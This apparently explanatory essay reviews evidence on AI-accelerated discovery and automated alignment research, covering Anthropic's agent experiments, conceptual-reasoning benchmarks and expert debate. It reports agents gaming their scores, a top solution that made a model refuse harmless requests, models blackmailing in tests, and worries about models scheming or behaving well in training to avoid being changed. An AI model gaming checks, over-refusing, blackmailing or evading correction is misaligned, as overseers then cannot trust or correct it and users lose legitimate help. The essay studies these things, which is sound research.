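If AI systems can make discoveries by generating many ideas and filtering them well, discoveries should have accelerated in fields where people can easily check them. *How much has discovery accelerated?* compared public records from three such fields in August 2026.

The developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 security vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of the 39. For cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, the number rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. The cURL vulnerabilities marked as found by AI were more often minor than the others. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited also grew much more slowly than the number found. Most vulnerabilities are new instances of familiar kinds of mistake, so a large increase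 is better evidence of thorough searching than of new concepts.

According to the note, progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists, and the number of new combinatorics papers had roughly doubled between January and July. The October release has since made it much clearer that problems are being solved faster.

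The note tracked seven long-running efforts to make algorithms better or faster and found no clear acceleration in any of them. This is surprising because a program can score solutions to these problems at least as easily as it can check a proof. Only one change to the chess program Stockfish credited a language model, and the change made the program 0.6% faster. AI had made five contributions to a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

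A good judge is therefore not enough if few of the ideas it has to choose from are improvements. People have worked on some of these algorithms for decades and may have left little to find. They may also have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on searches for faster algorithms. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep better training methods secret, so some of the missing acceleration may have happened without appearing in public records.

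## Automated alignment research on problems with a score

Some alignment problems can be scored automatically, so an AI agent can test its ideas and keep the ones that work. Anthropic has used such problems to study automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human direction. In two experiments from 2026, these agents outscored human researchers, mostly by improving on methods that people had already published.

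### Learning from a weak teacher

The April experiment studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for people and trains a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teacher compared pairs of chatbot replies and labelled the one it rated better in each. The student then trained on those labels, including the wrong ones.

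The score for a training method is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. It compares the student's accuracy after this training with the teacher's accuracy and with a ceiling, which is what the same student achieves when it trains on correct labels:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, for a PGR of 0.75. Any score above 0 means the student outperformed the source of its labels, as some of the chess models did.

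Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 different, deliberately vague starting points, such as reweighting the data or using tools that examine a model's internal activity. The agents developed their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code on a forum. They could not see the correct labels but could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Within five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, the researchers' best method would bring the student to 64.6% accuracy and the agents' best to 79.4%.

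The people had much less time, though, and were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively let the agents use the test data to choose between methods, so the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the winning method would do on fresh data.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.68, is simple enough to describe in full:

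1. The teacher labels every training example, and the agent's program records how confident the teacher is in each label.
2. The student trains on the more confident half of the examples, going through them twice.
3. The same student goes through all the examples three times, with its parameters changing half as fast as before.

This helps if the teacher is right more often when it is confident. For example, if the teacher is right 70% of the time on the confident half and 50% on the rest, the student starts with 30% wrong labels instead of the 40% in the full set. The smaller changes in the last step let the student learn from the remaining examples without losing what it has already learned.

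A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It first applies a technique that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 for finding a model's knowledge in its internal activity. It gives more weight to training examples where this technique and the teacher agree on the label. It then tries small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the two replies.

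### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A method could score well by exploiting quirks of one dataset, so the researchers tried two of the best methods on the new tasks of judging whether mathematics solutions and code were correct. They could adjust settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It depended heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

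The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the team may not have tested the best one.

The production method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, then corrects doubtful labels using the stronger model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they had the model pick reply A or B in a single token without reasoning first. One unsuccessful trial of one method is weak evidence that the others would fail, but it fits the researchers' observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit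 features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader set of problems, ten failures that researchers could already measure. These included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, privacy violations, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents had to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

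Four agents surveyed the literature before each main run. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the small target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Another copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or training examples written by a stronger model. Without the restriction on training examples, an agent could have succeeded by having the target model imitate Claude.

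The score for each benchmark resembles PGR. It is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one that the method closes. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its overall score is

$$\sqrt[3]{0.9\times0.9\times0.1}\approx 0.43$$

The ordinary average would be 0.63. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

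According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations and talks to a model to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

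These results depended on having several benchmarks. When a team of agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the target model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Instruction-following scores still fell for all ten reported methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, but the tests were too small for drops of that size to be statistically significant. In the August version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the researchers wrote that the reported methods preserved general capability. They later changed this to "largely preserves" and dropped "reliably"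 from the title.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to write down a training method for a failure they had studied. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This took the agents 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

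Still, the researchers decline to call this a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. If a good idea had one badly chosen setting, its author could not find out and fix it. The agents tested about 150 methods for each failure and could build on whatever worked. In the earlier studies by Si and colleagues, untested AI ideas looked better than human ones until people carried them out, whereas in this study the human ideas were the ones not tested beforehand.

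Picking the best of many results also inflates the agents' score. If 150 methods are equally good but random variation moves each measured score up or down by about three points, the highest score will typically be about eight points too high.

Comparing the agents' best result with the average human result can also make the agents' lead look larger. On deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap in one run, while the proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

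Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Agents are cheap for that kind of search. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

### Training a stronger model

Developers would eventually like each generation of models to help align the next, more capable one. As an early test, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial training related to alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten failures together, without making any of them significantly worse. To keep each test quick, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not invent new training methods.

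Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it chose among its solutions using scores from the same kind of audit as the final comparison. Anthropic estimated that Sonnet 5's solution was about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's production procedure, but that procedure also has to deal with a much broader range of problems than these ten failures. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

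### How original the methods were

The agents mostly followed the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on work published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. But on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimization about halfway through, once it produced better scores.

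They also relied on access to that literature. In one test on sycophancy without internet access, agents with a survey of published methods closed 29.4% of the gap, and agents without one closed 20.7%. However, the researchers ran each condition only once in this test, and when they did repeat a condition, the results differed by more than that.

The agents' winning method for sycophancy combined two techniques that other researchers had already developed, and the combination worked well. The method used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes, to push the model away from sycophantic answers. It then trained the model on the better answers this produced. In separate runs, agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap. Agents that could also train a model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%,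 and agents with no such limits closed 26.4%.

On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The human researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model gave in. The agent ingeniously refined this existing idea by using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything it read.

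A preference for familiar methods does not show that the agents were incapable of anything else, because the score rewarded only improvement. To encourage originality, Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches with a filter that let agents test a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently surprising. Language models also rated the winning methods for novelty on a scale from 1 to 100:

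| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the agents' best method, without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the agents' best method, with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Effect of the filter on the benchmark score | Better | About the same |
| Effect of the filter on behaviour in Petri audits | Worse | Much better |

The agents could therefore produce methods that seemed much more original than the human ideas without scoring worse on the benchmarks. But the filter favored methods that a language model rated as novel, so it is less surprising that language models then rated the winning methods highly. For sycophancy, the more novel method did better on the benchmarks but hardly improved on the untrained model in the audits.

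On the researchers' scale, a score from 61 to 80 means a substantial departure from earlier work, such as a combination most researchers would not think of. Even the filtered methods scored too low to count as new mechanisms, which requires a score above 80. They also did not meet the stricter standard for a conceptual breakthrough, because none gave alignment researchers a new concept for posing or solving other problems.

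The methods from the April experiment are similar. Wen and colleagues call a few of them "alien", including one that keeps only the examples whose labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar texts. That method combines standard tools for finding similar examples and checking whether a label is predictable. The researchers could understand all the methods and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to come up with them. Several methods came from directions the researchers had expected to fail, so the agents helped by testing ideas that seemed unpromising, even when the parts were familiar.

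### Why starting directions helped in one experiment only

Human direction made a large difference in the April experiment. Without assigned starting points, the nine agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially training the student on its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, but they improved more slowly and finished well below the agents with assigned starting points.

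In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a complete idea from a human researcher and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. The agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then change or abandon it.

Part of the explanation is probably that a vague direction is more useful to an agent than a finished proposal. "Try reweighting the data" leaves the agent free to look for a version that works. While developing the April experiment, Wen and colleagues tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents made much less progress. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but did not work, and the agents wasted time on them instead of following up early results.

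The agents may also have already known most of what the human ideas contained. All the agents in the later experiment had a survey of published methods, and the people drew on much of the same literature. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison shows only that agents did as well when they chose their own direction. It does not show that human ideas are useless, because the agents learned from human ideas in both conditions.

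The directions in the April experiment also kept the agents working on different things, while in most later runs all five started from the same human idea. To test whether variety would help, the researchers gave five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. The agents explored more widely at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Averaged over seven runs, teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. If one approach works much better than the rest and the literature already points to it, sending agents in other directions helps little.

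Chance may also have contributed to the contrast between the experiments, because the April comparison had only one team of nine agents in each condition. The later experiment also used a newer model.

### What people still had to do

Before the agents could start, people had to turn a concern about AI into something they could measure. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI did this for the problem of supervising more capable systems when they devised the weak-to-strong experiment. That step has a better claim to be a conceptual breakthrough than any of the methods the agents found. The experiment gave other researchers a problem to work on, including Wen and colleagues three years later.

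People also had to build measures that rewarded the right thing. For the April experiment, they chose two models with a large enough gap in ability and removed patterns that would have let a model guess the labels. For the later experiment, they read about 25 examples from each candidate benchmark and 25 of a model's responses to check that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour.

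Even a well-designed score can reward the wrong solution. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring solution got 48 points, while the best one the researchers accepted got 22. But the highest-scoring solution made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and added a rule against it before the run began. Excessive refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

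Agents in both experiments sometimes gamed the score. In the April experiment, they found ways to do this that nobody on the team had predicted. In the later one, the researchers confirmed attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and none of these produced a method that the team reported as a success.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They also suggest that running many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas will work. Both experiments support this for choosing a method once the problem and the score exist. They provide much less evidence that agents could choose the problem, since people had done that before either experiment began. Some failures are too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.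 Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems, so that people know what to measure.

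## Alignment research without a score

Before Anthropic's agents could outscore human researchers, people had to choose the problems and decide how to measure success. The third premise of the sceptical argument concerns this kind of work, and holds that aligning AI far more capable than people needs concepts that recombination cannot produce. Assessing that premise requires knowing what the work consists of and how much of it remains.

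### What makes research conceptual

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, and an evaluator only has to check whether the number went up. Most ordinary science has no single number, but experiments and mathematics still limit what researchers can reasonably believe. In conceptual research neither helps much, so people rely on "just thinking about it" and on arguing with each other. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements last a very long time.

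Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include early proposals for having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, attempts to define agency mathematically, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is also partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Work can stop being conceptual when it becomes testable. Researchers spent years discussing models that hide their real goals during training before any model was capable enough to experiment on. Carlsmith's criterion is whether a test is available by the time people have to judge the work.

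Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work differently. Empirical research consists of experiments that take a notion of the developers' goal as given. Conceptual research improves the understanding of that goal, including how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt therefore counts benchmark design as conceptual, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part.

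By this definition, people did all the conceptual work in Anthropic's two experiments before the agents started. Carlsmith's definition counts less of that work as conceptual. Researchers can test whether a benchmark gives stable results, but they currently have no test that can show a high score would mean a superhuman system was safe. Cotton-Barratt points out that developers may be better at designing a sensible training process than at measuring what it produces. If so, optimizing for the best available measure could make a system less aligned than following their own judgement would.

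### Three unsettled questions

Choosing what to measure is itself a part of alignment research that has no score. Developers cannot safely give a very capable AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in tests, and argue that it predicts how the AI would behave in those situations. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

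Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn about later models from today's. They can test safety methods on "model organisms", which are models they have trained to misbehave. They know the right answer because they planted the fault. Further experiments can show that a method works on more planted faults, but someone still has to argue that a fault that arose by itself in a much more capable system would be similar enough for the method to work.

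In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith considers a highly capable AI that might be able to predict how a person will react to anything it could say. Which of its statements would count as manipulation depends on what the word means. Brainwashing clearly would count, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case. An experiment can measure how far each choice of words changes people's minds, but it cannot determine which of those changes wrong the person.

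### Whether ease of checking is all that matters

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought these categories were a distraction and that the only important difference was whether progress is easy or hard to verify. The commenter argued that good scientists often work out the truth from hints, then gather evidence until their opponents have to give in. Biology gets rid of bad theories this way, but bad philosophy can last forever because nobody can produce that kind of evidence against it. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he kept the categories because they help explain why some work is easy to verify. He thinks experiments and formal methods are among the main reasons.

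Another commenter raised a more serious disagreement, arguing that ordinary science is full of conceptual work, and gave an example from neuroscience. Published figures for how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals include both about 1 millisecond and about 10. The commenter believed that the lower figure measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. If so, repeating both experiments would produce the same two numbers, and somebody would still have to notice the hidden assumption that both measure reabsorption.

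Carlsmith agreed that science needs this kind of thinking, but said that if an AI suggested the hidden assumption, people could probably test the suggestion. The commenter answered that people can check a flaw an AI reports, but if it reports none, they cannot check that it missed nothing. Carlsmith thought this was no worse in alignment than elsewhere, since an AI asked for a better network design might also fail to mention the best one. The comparison works when a missed idea only slows progress, but in a safety case, one missed consideration can make the conclusion wrong, and the argument may look just as convincing without it.

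### Whether alignment needs new concepts

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses a scale by his Anthropic colleague Chris Olah of how hard alignment might be. The scale runs from building the steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Hubinger thinks alignment is near the steam engine end if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect. He thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

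But a hard problem does not necessarily need new concepts. Engineers improved steam engines for about a century before anyone had a theory of heat that explained them. The Apollo programme took an enormous amount of work, but it reached the Moon using mostly Newton's mechanics. Of the three, only P versus NP clearly seems to need new ideas, because researchers have proved that several of their standard methods cannot settle it. If alignment is as hard as Apollo, it may mostly need more labour, which automated researchers could supply.

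Hubinger considers most current models well aligned. He still worries, because developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem, in which people can read a model's output and see what went wrong. He worries most about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because it rewards a model for gaining resources and influence. A model that learned to pursue these might behave well during training to avoid being changed. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and in late 2025 he still thought developers had done too little reinforcement learning on such tasks to find out.

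Most of the research he recommends extends existing work, such as examining models' internal activity, building model organisms and studying how training generalises. Two items look more likely to need a new idea. One is a way to train models to report their true intentions, which resembles the unsolved problem of the honest reporter. The other is a method of oversight that keeps improving when people can no longer provide correct answers.

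Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that simple measures have worked very well. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people in tests, Anthropic made some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for its reward models. This behaviour fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models have also been more aligned by several measures, although not by enough to match the higher stakes.

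Leike does not expect these measures to be enough for superintelligence. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", and says that his team made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite spending much of the year on them. He argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They need to build a system they can trust that is as good as they are at alignment research, and they will be able to read and understand what such a system does. If it has poor research taste, developers could train it on examples of good taste, or let it try many things and filter the results.

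Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his team's research time. Their importance can't be judged by the time they take, since a bad choice of problem can waste all the work that follows. Filtering also depends on the judge's skill. In the earlier calculation, the idea a poor judge picked from 4,000 was still below the human average.

Carlsmith's view is between these two. He is optimistic about building the first automated alignment researchers, but his optimism does not extend to the full path to safe superintelligence. He expects that path to require new ways of framing the problem that nobody can test right away. The first automated researchers would have to help find them.

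It is therefore plausible that alignment will at some point need conceptual work that is hard to check, which is a weak form of the third premise. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* also raises the worry that alignment depends more on conceptual breakthroughs than AI capabilities research does. But neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith argues that recombining existing ideas couldn't produce the missing concepts, and it is difficult to see how anyone could show this about concepts that nobody has yet. The sceptic can also be pessimistic without the premise. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even an easy alignment problem could end in human extinction if governments and developers do not take the risk seriously enough.

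### How well models judge arguments

Researchers need a way to grade conceptual work to find out how good models are at it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much good they do overall, is correct. But its supporters and opponents can agree that it has trouble with infinite amounts of good, and that this objection is nearly irrelevant if the supporter was only discussing finite cases.

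Their dataset, LMCA, pairs short texts that defend a position with arguments against them. Experts rate each counterargument from 0 to 1, both overall and for qualities such as correctness, clarity, strength (how well the attack succeeds) and centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the position). For example, the main rater gave one objection to a voting system 0.67 for strength and 0.5 for centrality. The product of the two is about 0.34, close to the rater's overall score of 0.35.

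One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains a moral claim. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 is only about what somebody believes. According to another critique, the hidden moral claim is in premise 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated that one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 wrongly accepted the first critique, scoring it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

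LMCA is the main part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic introduced in August 2026. By then LMCA had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 arguments. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100.

The index also includes a test called ACCoRD, which checks whether separate copies of a model give consistent answers to related questions. Suppose one copy gives a 30% chance that a future model will be scheming, and another gives a 40% chance that it will be scheming *and* pass its safety tests. These answers contradict each other, because the second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand.

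The remaining part, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself. These questions have correct answers. According to Epoch AI, random guessing would get 40% of them right, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

The index is a weighted average:

$$\text{CRI}=0.6\times\text{LMCA}+0.2\times\text{ACCoRD}+0.2\times\text{DTBench}$$

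A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing. Experts' ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. With 100 on the other two parts, the ceiling for the total score is 0.6 × 85 + 40 = 91. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to reach its limit in about a year. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 despite doing better on many other benchmarks, so general capability does not fully determine a model's score.

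These results are good evidence that models are getting better at recognising bad arguments. However, LMCA largely measures agreement with one expert, because Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Other experts' ratings agreed with each other and with Cooper's more closely than the models' ratings did, but people with similar training may make the same mistakes.

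The index does not yet measure whether a model can produce original ideas. It tests whether models can judge arguments supplied by someone else, avoid contradicting themselves and answer set questions. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a test in which a model writes a new argument against a position and a second model rates it. This would measure a limited kind of originality, because the position would still come from someone else. A model could write an excellent objection to every existing proposal for detecting scheming without coming up with a better proposal.

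Better judges could still help models that generate many ideas. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B. Before training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert considered nearly worthless, but to only 10% of equally bad critiques by people. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of these critiques such a high score. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply learned to mark down certain phrases. The researchers want to use judges like this to train other models, but expect that training to push those models toward outputs that fool the judge.

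### Refining a definition

Conceptual work usually takes more than one step. Someone proposes a definition, someone else finds a counterexample, and the first person revises the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this for 20 everyday concepts, including friend, game, expert and lying. A philosopher wrote a simple starting definition for each. One copy of a model then produced counterexamples, and another copy revised the definition after each one.

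Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds, six times for each concept. In a longer version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In half the runs, the models could see all earlier counterexamples and repairs. Opus 4.5 judged the results, and five people trained in philosophy or linguistics checked 60 of the counterexamples.

One starting definition of a game was an activity done for fun. Opus objected that a stressed professional poker player is still playing a game, and all five people accepted this. Opus later accepted make-believe play without any rules as a game that the new definition left out, but four of the five people did not think it was a game.

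| Mixed models | At the start | After about 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples that Opus judged valid | 48% | 9% |
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The fall in valid counterexamples could be a sign of progress, since a better definition should be harder to attack. But the definitions stopped becoming more accurate after about two rounds and kept getting longer. The models were instructed not to just list exceptions, yet their definitions increasingly became lists of special cases. Some criteria were also repeatedly added and removed. For example, the requirement that an expert understand underlying principles appeared and disappeared about four times in each run. Showing the models the earlier rounds made almost no difference.

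The models also accepted counterexamples too readily. The people accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60%. When a person and Opus disagreed, Opus had nearly always accepted a counterexample that the person rejected. People also disagreed with each other, and any two of them gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time.

The models responded to difficult cases by patching their definitions, much as Kuhn's scientists do in periods of normal science. A conceptual breakthrough might have been a short definition that covered many of the cases together. That may be too much to ask, because some philosophers think a word like "game" has no such definition. Drucker and Mahowald note that philosophers do improve their analyses over long periods, but they did not give people the same task, so people might also get stuck within ten rounds. The result is a reason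 to doubt that more rounds of criticism alone will lead to better concepts, but the models are now old, so the experiment is worth repeating with current ones.

### Being able to do philosophy and being disposed to do it

Alignment researchers need to define more important words than "game". Developers want AI systems to be honest and to avoid manipulating people, and future systems will have to apply these ideas to situations no person has faced. Carlsmith compares this to a machine learning model having to generalize to cases unlike any of its training examples. Philosophers do something similar when they test a theory of right action on strange cases and revise either the theory or their intuitions.

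Carlsmith calls the result "human-like philosophy", meaning philosophy that people would endorse after reflection. He avoids the word "correct" because there may be no single correct way to extend a concept such as manipulation, even though people care a great deal about how an AI extends it. An AI therefore needs two things:

- the capability to do this kind of philosophy well
- the disposition to actually do it when it makes decisions.

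Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability sooner or later and is more worried about whether they will be disposed to use it. The Conceptual Reasoning Index provides evidence only about capability. A model could rate arguments about manipulation exactly as an expert would and still not act on those arguments when persuading someone.

An AI could often, but not always, ask people what they want. If it can predict that one wording of the question will get a yes and another a no, choosing the wording is already a decision about manipulation. Carlsmith also warns against exaggerating the importance of philosophy. An AI does not need a sophisticated theory to know that it should not kill people or lie about its motives, and people get many philosophical questions wrong without disaster.

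For this reason, some people don't want developers to improve models' conceptual reasoning. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming. Supporters of improving it accept the risk but expect the benefits to safety research to be larger. Which side is right depends partly on whether models already have bad goals, because better reasoning is more dangerous in models that do.

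### What AI systems have contributed so far

Leike offers some evidence that models can suggest alignment research. He reports that since Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), Claude has passed the brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team gives to job candidates. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that leading models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates and that he found them helpful for thinking through conceptual questions.

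Neither of them describes an alignment concept that came from a model, and Anthropic's two experiments did not produce one, even when the agents had to propose surprising methods. None of this work documents an AI system introducing a concept that alignment researchers then adopted. Passing an interview is much weaker evidence than adoption, because interviewers judge an idea before anyone has tried it, which is also when the AI proposals that Si and colleagues studied looked best.

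There may be unrecorded cases. A researcher who talks through a problem with a model may not remember, or may not say, which of them thought of the useful distinction. Alignment is also a small field, and people take years to decide which concepts are worth keeping.

Carlsmith suggests a more direct test, which is to withhold recent results in a field such as string theory from a model's training data and see whether non-experts can use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could do something similar with conceptual alignment papers by giving a model only the earlier literature and asking it what the field is missing. The model might pose the same problem as the withheld paper, which would be impressive if nothing had leaked. If it posed a different problem, people would have to think and argue about whether that problem was just as good.

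## What this means for plans to automate alignment research

There is no documented case of an AI system producing an alignment concept. How much this matters depends on whether plans to automate alignment research need models to supply such concepts, as the fourth premise of the sceptical argument claims. Some plans do, but others leave the concepts to people, at least at first.

### From a minimum viable product to replacing researchers

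In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, borrowed the business term "minimum viable product" for an AI system just good enough at alignment research to help people solve the rest of the problem. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. The team was given four years and promised a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, but other researchers kept working on the idea.

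Carlsmith defines the goal as AI labour that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks people should aim for this before they aim for a safe superintelligence. A safe superintelligence could also do alignment research, so the more modest system cannot be harder to build. If people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the modest system, and its help would probably speed up the remaining work. If they could not, they might still succeed with its help. He accepts that this route could also fail, for example because research at the level of the best human experts might never be enough.

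In February 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote about a more demanding goal than Carlsmith's, an AI that people trust enough to replace human researchers. Carlsmith's system might still rely on human supervision, and he uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer do anything meaningful to keep the research safe or good.

These plans ask for very different amounts of originality:

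| Plan | What AI has to do | Who supplies new concepts |
|---|---|---|
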